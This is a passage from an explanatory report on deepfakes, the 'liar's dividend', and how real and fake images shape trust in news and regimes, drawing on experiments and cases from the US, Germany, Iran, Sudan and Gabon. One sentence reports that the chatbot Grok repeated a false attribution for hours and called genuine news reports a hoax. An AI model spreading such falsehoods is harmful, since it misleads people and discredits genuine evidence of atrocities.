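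The wording of the denial may also explain some of the gap between text and video. A politician can dispute a written report by suggesting that somebody made a mistake, but calling a clip a deepfake implies that somebody fabricated it. The public's trust in video may hurt politicians who are telling the truth, since people who disbelieve false claims that a clip is fake may disbelieve true ones too.

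### Whether the lie beats an ordinary denial

The October 2021 experiment is the most useful for judging what blaming misinformation adds to a simple denial. Participants read that the politician had blamed misinformation, simply denied the story, or apologised. Blaming misinformation produced more support than apologising. It also produced slightly more support than the simple denial, but the difference of 0.06 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

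The liar's dividend may therefore be no larger than what liars have always gained by saying "I didn't do it". But Schiff and colleagues raise the possibility that even a simple denial works better now that people are used to hearing about fake news, and their data can't rule it out. Either way, deepfakes matter more for video, because flatly denying video evidence used to sound absurd, whereas written reports were always fairly easy to deny.

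It is also unclear whether the lie works by changing what people believe. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. When the politician did not respond, 44 percent thought so, compared with 36 percent after the uncertainty claim and 35 percent after the rallying claim. In earlier experiments, they asked more vaguely whether the story was true and found no consistent change. Some people may support a politician for fighting back even if they don't believe the denial.

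None of the claims lowered general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the misinformation claim than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after a simple denial, most likely because an apology raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right. In Alyukov and Zavadskaya's Russian experiment, a single accusation of fakery likewise did not change general trust in the media. One lie of this kind seems to protect the liar without making the public more cynical, though neither study tested the effect of repeated lies.

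A fact check removed the gain in an experiment in the spring of 2021. Participants who read the uncertainty claim followed by a statement rejecting it supported the politician about as much as if the politician had stayed silent. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the gain without the fact check was only 0.08 standard deviations. Everyone in that group also saw the correction immediately, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

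### A German experiment in which the lie worked on video

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it was too early to conclude that video was safe. They did their fieldwork in early 2024, so their participants had seen or heard much more about deepfakes, but this was still before today's video generators. They recruited Germans through social media and a survey-sharing platform. After they excluded careless respondents, 182 people remained. Their average age was 30, and 63 percent were students.

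Each participant watched a genuine clip in which one of two American state politicians, a Republican or a Democrat, slurred their words. Grohmann and colleagues asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the clip a deepfake, and half read an apology, both written by the researchers.

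| | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, second politician (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the first clip was manipulated (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the second clip was manipulated (1 to 7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation. That is ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found with text. The response accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in those ratings and about 11 percent in beliefs about manipulation.

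On the manipulation scale, 4 meant undecided. For the second clip, the lie moved the average viewer from leaning towards "genuine" to undecided, which is all that a strategy of doubt requires. Viewers of the first clip averaged close to undecided even after an apology. They may have been suspicious of video in general or of this clip in particular, since anyone can make speech sound slurred by slowing a recording down.

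The comparison with an apology makes the large effect hard to interpret. An apology confirms the misconduct, so it should lower a politician's ratings whatever people think of the clip. In Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis, the belief that somebody had manipulated the video explained only 0.20 of the total 1.22-point gap. The other five-sixths must have some other explanation, and the obvious one is that confessing lowered the politician's ratings. Without a group that heard nothing from the politician, it's impossible to say how far the lie raised ratings and how far the apology lowered them.

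Grohmann and colleagues defend using an apology as the comparison by arguing that politicians customarily apologized for incriminating footage before deepfakes existed. If so, the experiment measures what a politician gains from having a new alternative to apologizing. But politicians could always stay silent too, and Schiff and colleagues used silence as their comparison for video.

Other differences between the studies could also matter. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German participants were watching strangers, and had no party loyalty to defend and no vote to cast. Drunkenness also calls a politician's competence into question more directly than an offensive remark does, and Grohmann and colleagues measured competence. Public discussion of deepfakes had also grown a great deal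 between 2022 and 2024. If that was the main reason, falsely calling real footage fake should work even better in 2026, but the only good way to find out would be to repeat the American experiments with new participants.

As in the American studies, the false claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media. People who thought the clip was manipulated did trust the media a little less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.

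Neither team worked in an autocracy, so their results may not hold there. A false claim of fakery might work better if every television channel repeats it and the only prominent fact checks are pseudo fact checks, but worse if people already assume that the government lies. Participants in both countries could also judge a politician without fear, so their answers reveal little about what people would dare to think or do about a ruler.

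### The graves at Minab

In the best-documented recent case, an authoritarian government supplied the evidence and its opponents called it fake, a reversal of the usual roles. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, by Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), attributes the attack to the United States and cites Iranian figures of around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren.

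On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the government immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was real. The Indian fact check *Mass burial of students in Iran* (Alt News, 2026) traced it to Araghchi's post and to Reuters, which had distributed it the same day, crediting Iranian sources. The Iranian embassy in India had posted more pictures of the burial site, and Alt News matched one of them to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps.

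Alt News was in fact answering a different accusation. An Indian lawyer had replied to a politician who shared the photograph by saying that it showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the reply had over 600,000 views. People attacked other images of the school in similar ways:

- Social media users claimed that a picture of the destruction came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to the European Broadcasting Union, in EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, X's chatbot Grok repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax.
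- A viral post claimed that footage of crowds outside the ruined building showed a school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014. The German broadcaster DW found that the footage was authentic and did not show Peshawar.

These older accusations worked without mentioning AI, so synthetic media did not create the habit of dismissing inconvenient pictures. But they include a place and a date, so a checker can look for the original photograph from Indonesia or Kabul and fail to find it. Calling a picture AI-made gives a checker no original to look for, and the accuser doesn't need to know of an earlier event that looks similar.

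The people who doubted the photograph of the graves had some reason to. Rigot points out that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as a foreign fabrication, and it was now asking people to trust a photograph from its foreign minister. Real fakes were also circulating. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, with help from a forensics expert, established that a different picture of the burial, widely shared in Britain, was AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag that, according to EBU, Google's detector identified as made with Google's own AI. Anyone who had heard about the schoolbag had grounds to suspect the photograph of the graves, although one picture being fake doesn't prove that another is.

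The accusation did much less harm to the foreign minister than to the families, who had to prove that their children were dead. Rigot describes a similar burden on Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. He spent hours arguing that he was real after users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled, as they often are on cheap textiles.

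### Accusations with technical evidence

Some people who call real footage fake now supply what looks like proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases from March 2026. In one, after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet, and The Guardian and The Telegraph later published the photographs. A self-described visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from two chatbots, and concluded that the photographs were very likely all AI-generated.

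Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps did not look like the output of any genuine forensic tool, and one thought AI had made them. Kouchari published his originals beside the versions he had heavily edited. He wrote that he knew this would not convince his accusers, and later deleted the post. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in the frame. The two men supplied the same picture agency, so they weren't wholly independent witnesses, but two sets of matching photographs are much harder to dismiss than one.

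In the other case, an account calling itself a research institute challenged the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new supreme leader. Its analysis drew more than 600,000 views. The account had examined a screenshot of an Instagram post rather than the photograph itself, and screenshots introduce distortions. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented the normal effects of image compression, but by then the accusation had gained acceptance among Iranians abroad.

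Both cases show a weakness in the fact-check result from the American experiments. In those experiments, everyone in one group read both the lie and the correction. In these cases, the correction came later and reached fewer people, many of whom already distrusted its source.

### Officials who don't say which pictures they mean

Officials can cast doubt on footage without making a claim that fact checkers could test. In October 2026, protests over living costs in France turned into riots and looting, and President Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. President Emmanuel Macron responded on 21 October that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others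 blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

Such images did exist. Two days earlier, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) had identified one by an invisible watermark and several visual glitches. On the day Macron spoke, Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) identified another. The report doesn't suggest that he called a genuine picture fake, so this isn't a known case of the liar's dividend.

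His remark shows how little separates an honest warning from the uncertainty route. A listener who doesn't know which pictures the president means could apply his words to any picture of the riots, including a real one of police losing control of a street. Dastis's 2017 reference to old photographs was similar. He too may have seen some fakes, but his words also cast doubt on the genuine pictures of police violence. An official who identifies the false image and says how anyone can check it avoids this problem, but gives up the benefit of leaving everything else in doubt.

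### Who benefits most

Calling footage fake takes no money, equipment or skill, and a government's opponents can do it as easily as the government can. It can even threaten a ruler. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. In Iran, the tactic hurt the government even when its evidence was real. The government had lost so much credibility by lying that in June 2025, as Rigot reports, some Iranians assumed it was exaggerating or inventing the death toll from American and Israeli strikes.

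But governments have an advantage when they control the scene. The Iranian state could send photographers to Minab and Niloofar Square, release more pictures when people doubted the first ones, and publish them through its ministries and embassies. As anlen and Alimardani point out, nothing comparable existed to document the thousands of protesters whom Iranian security forces had killed that January. Evidence of those killings had to come from people who risked arrest by filming and could rarely identify themselves to vouch for the footage.

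A state can also cut witnesses off from one another. After the strikes began, the Iranian authorities reduced internet connectivity to about 1 percent of its usual level, which left the people closest to events least able to confirm or correct the record. In the example of the police killing, several independent clips could make up for the weakness of one. If a government keeps the other clips from getting out, it has to call only one video fake, and no other footage will contradict it.

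## What exposure to AI fakes does to trust in news

Fakes might make people distrust true reports even if no official ever calls a real recording fake. An early experiment on this, published in 2020, used a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele had made it with BuzzFeed in 2018 as a warning about the technology. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed each of 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions: a 4-second clip, a 26-second clip, or the full video, in which Peele appears and reveals the trick. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the insulting name used in the video.

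Between 15 and 17 percent of each group said he had, so the short clips deceived no more people than the full video did. But the two short clips left 35 and 37 percent of viewers unsure, compared with 27.5 percent for the full video. Unsure viewers trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, cite the experiment as evidence that deepfakes increase uncertainty.

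Its evidence on trust is much weaker. The short clips made an extra 8.5 percent of viewers unsure, which would lower average trust by only about 0.015 points, and the analysis found no other effect on trust. Every group also watched a deepfake, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one lowers trust.

### What newer fakes do to viewers

Some later fakes deceived many more people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger in which deepfakes of invented scandals convinced over 40 percent of a representative American sample. Text and audio versions were just as convincing. The Obama clip may have deceived few people because the insult was out of character for someone known for his composure. A more plausible fake may produce false belief instead of the doubt that clip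 produced.

A fake can also hurt its target even when most viewers doubt it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed some of more than 3,000 American and Dutch participants a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of a moderate Dutch politician attacking immigrants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought worse of the politicians, especially viewers who had previously supported them. Fact checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

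The fakes in that experiment had small visual glitches, and actors provided the voices. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found that such flaws can reduce a video's credibility, using an educational video they had altered with 2023 tools. Newer generators produce fewer of these flaws. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a video was AI-generated 62.5 percent of the time.

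Earlier studies found that people tend to accept videos as real, but Xue and colleagues' participants hardly leaned either way. This implies that they called real clips AI-generated about as often as they took AI-generated ones for real, more than a third of the time in each case. By the measure of evidential force used in the police example, a viewer's impression that a clip looks real therefore has a ratio of only about 1.7. People who have to look for AI are probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed, so viewers may reject fewer real clips in daily life. The experiment also didn't measure trust in news, and a person can misjudge a silent clip of an everyday scene and still trust a newspaper.

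### Seeing more false news

Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian tested whether a higher share of false news lowers trust. Their abstract, which appears in Ethical Psychology's *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (2025), describes two online experiments in which 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines. Depending on the group, 17, 33, 50, 66 or 83 percent of the headlines were false. People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less and became more overconfident in their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. But they were no better or worse at telling them apart, and they did not rate the headlines as less accurate.

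Someone following Bayes's rule would doubt each headline more as the share of false headlines rose. For example, suppose true headlines sound right twice as often as false ones. A headline that sounds right then has a 91 percent chance of being true if 17 percent of all headlines are false, but only a 29 percent chance if 83 percent are. Participants seem to have noticed that a lot of the news was false, since their trust fell, but they did not apply that when judging individual headlines.

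This result is mixed for a ruler who wants people to doubt a damaging report. Many fakes could lower trust in the media and still leave people willing to believe the report when they see it. The loss of trust might matter more later, if it leads people to stop reading the news. In Alyukov and Zavadskaya's Russian experiment, a single debunking did not lower trust in the media, so lowering it may take many false items.

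*Misinformation in action* studied the same question outside the laboratory by combining repeated surveys of Americans with records of what they did online. It found that people who had seen more fake news trusted the mainstream media less, whichever party they supported. Moderates and conservatives who had seen more of it also had more confidence in political institutions, at a time when, in the words of the subtitle, their "side is in power". That combination would benefit a ruler. But the study can't show that fake news caused either change, and most of the fake news these people saw leaned right, so its political message may have mattered more than its falsehood.

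### Warnings that discredit real footage

Warnings about fakes can also make people suspicious of real footage. Ternovski and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 2020, when political deepfakes were rare and news coverage of them was mostly alarming. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

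Participants then rated from −3 to 3 how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among those who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip might well have surprised them. A warning raised the share who agreed that it was a deepfake from 24 to 35 percent. It also lowered the share who were undecided from 46 to 41 percent, so it did more than make people unsure. Participants who were warned were 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, even though they had just watched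 him do so.

A government could exploit this with an entirely truthful public information campaign. Macron's remark about unspecified AI-generated images might have had a similar effect, whatever he intended. But in these experiments the warning appeared directly above the video, which is rare in daily life. Hameleers and colleagues gave some participants general advice on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news, and the advice had almost no measurable effect.

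Better instruction may help. A researcher reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But someone who calls every video fake will also catch every deepfake, so a full assessment of such training has to include how many real videos people reject afterwards.

Fact checks and news coverage can have the same side effect as warnings. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested both, along with tips for judging the news, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in autumn 2022. Each participant in the six test groups saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. For each intervention, one group saw a common version and another saw a version the researchers had designed to cause less suspicion. Participants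 then rated true and false claims. The table shows changes relative to a control group, on scales a few points wide.

| Intervention | Belief in false claims, US | Scepticism about true claims, US | Belief in false claims, Poland | Scepticism about true claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | No clear change |
| Fact check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change | −0.29 | +0.16 |
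| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | +0.10 | No clear change | +0.16 |
| News report on misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | No clear change | +0.13 |
| News report adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | No clear change | +0.14 |

Most of the interventions made people more sceptical of true claims, including the versions that Hoes and colleagues had designed to avoid this. In the United States, fact checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones, but no other intervention did. In Poland, nothing clearly helped, and the ordinary news report on misinformation made people worse at telling the two apart.

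None of the interventions had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong, the least democratic of the three places. People there may have already made up their minds about politics, or may have had more experience with misinformation. The result might also reflect the participants' ages, since only 9 percent of those in Hong Kong were 55 or older, compared with about a third elsewhere.

People doubted individual true claims here, but their general trust in institutions such as the media mostly did not change. A survey that only measures trust in the media could therefore miss the kind of doubt that protects a government from a particular report. Altay and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their experiments, where trust fell but ratings of individual headlines stayed the same.

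All of the effects had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later. So a single warning or fact check would protect a government only if it came at about the same time as the damaging report. People who see such messages every day may have no time to recover, but an experiment with one exposure can't show that.

### Less trust, more reading

A news outlet does not always lose readers when trust falls. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, where one of the researchers works. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two randomly assigned short picture quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other showed three pairs of real pictures and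 asked which countries they were taken in. Readers answered correctly 28 percent of the time in the AI quiz and 88 percent in the other.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms by about 0.05. (In an earlier version of the paper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) put the fall in trust at 0.1.) Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, though only by 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

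Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could track the browsing of about 6,000 participants. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often than the others. The difference then shrank, and after the fifth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. But after five months, subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were about a third less likely to have cancelled. That is a difference of just over 1 subscriber in 100, because few people cancelled in either group.

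Curiosity about AI does not seem to explain the extra visits. Readers did not open more articles about AI, and the increase came mainly from news on politics and the economy, while visits to sport news did not rise. The increase was also larger among people who had found the quiz hard, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

These findings may not generalise far. About 94 percent of participants already subscribed to the newspaper, so they had chosen a trusted outlet long before the quiz. The changes in attitude may not last, since a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. Readers also learned from the newspaper itself, in a calm setting, that fakes are hard to spot. They might respond differently if a fake deceived them during a riot.

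The same team has run a larger trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. According to the registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), a third received an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, a third received a different article, and a third received nothing. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

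### Why a trusted source gains value

Campante and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, but every outlet makes random errors. The variance of outlet *i*'s errors is *σᵢ*, and the higher the variance, the less readers use the outlet. Generative AI would add *Δ* to every outlet's variance, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the increase to *αΔ*, where *α* is between 0 and 1, by checking what it publishes.

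Suppose a reader follows a careful newspaper whose errors have a variance of 1 and a social media feed whose errors have a variance of 2. A standard way to combine such sources is to weight each by one divided by its variance, which gives the newspaper two-thirds of the weight. AI fakes then raise the feed's variance to 4, but the newspaper's rises only to 1.5 because it keeps out three-quarters of the extra error. The reader is right to trust the newspaper less, since it is less accurate than before, but its weight rises to 73 percent because the feed's variance has grown by a larger proportion.

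In this example, the newspaper gains only if its checking keeps out more than half of the extra error. If it keeps out exactly half, its weight stays at two-thirds, and if it keeps out none, its weight falls to 57 percent. A flood of fakes therefore helps outlets that can verify footage and hurts respectable ones that can't.

The model also requires readers to believe that outlets differ, so it fits sceptics but not cynics, who would have no reason to prefer the newspaper. Many people do seem to draw distinctions. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found that most media coverage blames social media for misinformation, and that in two experiments this coverage lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news.

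### Where the reliable outlet is out of reach

The German experiment can't show what happens where a government has banned independent outlets, driven them into exile or blocked their websites. The model suggests some answers, but they are inferences.

If no available outlet checks its reports, fakes make every source less reliable and people have nothing better to turn to. They might then give up on the news, as some Russians did after the invasion of Ukraine. A blocked outlet that people can still reach with special software should become more valuable, but mostly to those who already care about it. In the German experiment, the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers hardly changed their habits even though the newspaper was one click away. Even a little extra effort to reach a blocked outlet could cancel any gain among casual readers.

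Exile may also make an outlet worse at checking. An editor in another country can compare a video with satellite images, but can't easily send a reporter to the street where it was filmed. In the model, worse checking means a higher *α* and a smaller advantage over everyone else.

State media could even gain readers. The model ranks outlets by how much their errors vary, and the errors of a state channel that always slants its coverage the same way may vary little. People can allow for a familiar slant, as many Russians do with state television. If everything else becomes unreliable, a predictable channel may look like the best choice. Its owners can also deny other outlets the access they would need to check its reports.

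Sudan offers some evidence of how people judge recordings when they trust few media outlets. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studied comments on X during the civil war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers found it was AI-generated. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82 percent expressed distrust of the post and 9 percent expressed trust.

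Few of the sceptics had noticed the use of AI. Distrust of the presenter made up 37 percent of the reasons Mohamed identified in their comments, and AI only 10 percent. Another 16 percent came from people who seemed to accept the recording as real but defended what al-Burhan had said in it.

The year before, the politician Mubarak Ardol had dismissed a genuine recording of himself as AI-generated. Only 2 percent of 105 comments accepted his claim. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and inside jokes, an argument that better generators have since weakened. Others pointed to his reputation.

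The most-liked comments on political posts come from unusually engaged people, and they show what people were willing to write rather than what they believed. Still, both audiences relied heavily on what they already thought of the speaker. That can protect people from fakes spread by someone they distrust, but not from fakes spread by their own side. In another Sudanese case, a member of the public used AI to fake a recording of the paramilitary leader plotting with civilian politicians. Although the recording had been declared AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic and national television promoted it.

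## How cheap fakes can weaken the regimes themselves

A government that benefits when people doubt reports of its crimes may still need them to believe an air-raid warning, a growth figure or an announcement that the president is well. It can't easily choose which statements people doubt. If cheap fakes make people suspicious of everything, the government's own statements become less convincing, as does its critics' evidence. How much this hurts the government depends on what it needs people to do.

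### Warnings in wartime

In June 2025 Israel bombed Tehran and other Iranian cities for twelve days. After decades of official lies, some Iranians did not believe the strikes were dangerous. According to Rigot and Alimardani, they assumed the state was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves.

For this claim, Rigot and Alimardani cite *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025), an earlier article by Alimardani and Sam Gregory that gives a rather different account. According to that article, Iranian state media played down the damage and urged people to carry on as usual instead of evacuating. A resident of Tehran's Sattar Khan neighbourhood wrote during the war that "Israel has nothing to do with us", and that the clerics were more likely to kill him. Days before, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family in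 the same neighbourhood. A human rights group counted at least 417 civilian deaths by 25 June.

This man may have felt safe because state media reassured him, because Israel claimed to carry out only "precision strikes", or because he despised his own government. Distrust of the state does not seem to have made him cautious about its enemy's claims. Neither article reports how many people thought as he did.

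Warnings were also hard to trust. Israel's evacuation notices were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night, and Iran had shut down most of the internet. Rigot and Alimardani report that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the real ones. According to The New Arab's *Terrified Iranians flee countryside amid Israel's airstrikes*, the Iranian authorities had no official evacuation plan.

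A few fakes can be enough to make people ignore genuine warnings. Suppose a family will leave home if the chance of a strike after a warning is at least 20 percent, and a strike follows 60 percent of genuine warnings. If all warnings are genuine, the family leaves. But if three fakes circulate for every genuine warning and nobody can tell them apart, the chance of a strike after a warning falls to 15 percent, and the family stays.

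Israelis received fake alerts too. Ynet's *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts* reports that a text message told tens of thousands of people to stay out of bomb shelters, and that the National Cyber Directorate quickly announced it was false. A correction like that works only if people hear it and trust the agency that issues it. In GAMAAN's *Sources of Information About the 12-Day War*, an online survey of Iranians, only 27 percent named the state broadcaster among their main sources of war news, while 51 percent named social media and 43 percent named Iran International, an opposition channel based abroad. GAMAAN recruits through software for evading censorship, so its surveys probably overrepresent people who already avoid state media.

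Iranian state television also damaged its own credibility. In June 2025 it broadcast AI-generated pictures of Israeli F-35 jets supposedly shot down over Iran. On 28 February 2026, foreign media correctly reported that a strike had killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Kansara and Negahdari's *What Iranians are being told about the war* describes how a state television presenter asked viewers to "trust" him and called the news baseless.

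Distrust of the Iranian state has not made all Iranians passive either. In GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026), about 25 percent of respondents said they had joined the street protests that January. The recruitment method probably inflates this figure too, but even a much lower share would mean that millions of people protested.

### A presidential video in Gabon

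President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018. His government issued vague and sometimes conflicting statements about his health, then released a video of his New Year's address. Bongo moved stiffly and the scene looked staged. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him twice, argued that the video was a deepfake. A week after the video's release, soldiers went on state radio and announced a "national restoration council", but their coup attempt failed.

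The video of Bongo was probably genuine. Forensic analysis has not shown that it was a deepfake, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance to poor health, make-up and cosmetic surgery.

It is less clear how much the suspicion of a deepfake contributed to the coup attempt. The soldiers said the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). A genuine video of a visibly ill man could have done that too. The soldiers may also have wanted power already and used the video as a justification.

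Secrecy had made the video harder to believe. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* describes how the authorities censored local news sites that questioned the president's health. The public had few trusted reports to check the video against, and many people already suspected that the government was hiding something. In the earlier example of the police killing, the prevalence of fakes likewise made it harder for a suspected government to clear itself with genuine footage.

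The soldiers' doubts mattered more than most people's because officers who doubt that the president can still govern have a reason to consider who should replace him. By contrast, a ruler can survive for years while citizens disagree about who fired a missile.

### When East Germans could check the news

In 1989 tens of thousands of people were leaving East Germany for the West, and state television censored and distorted the story. In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) studied how viewers reacted by combining 17,551 ratings of state media from weekly surveys with daily records of West German television news. Most East Germans could watch West German channels, but some lived where the signal did not reach. Gläßel and Paula could therefore compare people who could check the official news with people who could not, as the gap between East and West German coverage changed from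 week to week.

East Germans who could receive West German television strongly disapproved of blatant censorship. Gläßel and Paula argue that the exposed censorship of the emigration crisis fuelled public outrage in the weeks before the revolution.

However, access to foreign television did not always hurt the regime. *Opium for the Masses*, an earlier study that also used the gaps in reception, found that East Germans who could watch West German channels were more satisfied with life and more supportive of the regime. They seem to have watched mainly for entertainment. Foreign channels may have helped the regime in calmer times and damaged it once viewers had an important lie to check.

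However, people in the Russian experiment on state television who learned to notice the bias on Rossiya-1 did not become more sceptical of the channel. A falsehood about something as visible as mass emigration may still anger viewers more than a bias they have long expected.

Cheap fakes could strengthen this backlash by giving state media more opportunities to get caught, or weaken it by making foreign reports less convincing. An East German who saw crowds of emigrants on a West German channel had little reason to think that somebody had faked them, but a viewer in 2026 might think so. Exposed lies are therefore most dangerous to a regime when people still trust another source enough to believe the exposure.

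### What a ruler can't learn from a frightened public

Rulers, too, need accurate information about which officials are failing, which policies people hate and how many people might protest. AI seems to offer them a way to get it without free elections or open debate, by analysing what people write and do.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning may mislead autocratic leaders. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic have a reason to falsify it, and a model trained on false figures will produce false conclusions. Democracies also train models on biased data, but people harmed by a biased system can protest, sue or vote. In an autocracy they often can't, so the leaders may never discover the error. Farrell restates the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), where he calls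 the problem fundamentally political and doubts that machine learning can solve it.

The political scientist Eddie Yang used data on Chinese censorship to test a related idea, that people who fear punishment hide their opinions and so leave less useful material for training AI. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people begin to say what they think, including opinions that were rare in its training data. More data did not easily solve the problem.

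A ruler can get around part of this data problem by using data from countries where people speak freely. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, points out that such data help authoritarian governments build AI for repression. Imperfect AI censorship can also still be useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan huge amounts of material and block some of it before it spreads, though it finds that the data problem persists.

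Yang's experiment was about silence, but fake posts could mislead a ruler too. Suppose 300 of 1,000 genuine posts on a forum complain about the government. Officials then add 2,000 cheerful posts, which reduces the share of complaints to 10 percent. If the central government knows how many posts the officials added, it can subtract them and get the true figure of 30 percent. But if it thinks they added only 1,000, it will calculate 15 percent. If they exaggerate and it believes they added 2,500, it will calculate 60 percent.

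Officials in Zhanggong emailed copies of their posts to claim credit, so their superiors could at least have counted the posts. AI-written posts from many offices and private contractors would be harder to track, especially if local officials used them to hide complaints about themselves. Reliable labels on AI-made content, which China's rules call for, could reduce the problem. A government could also rely on private surveys or the police, although people may lie to both.

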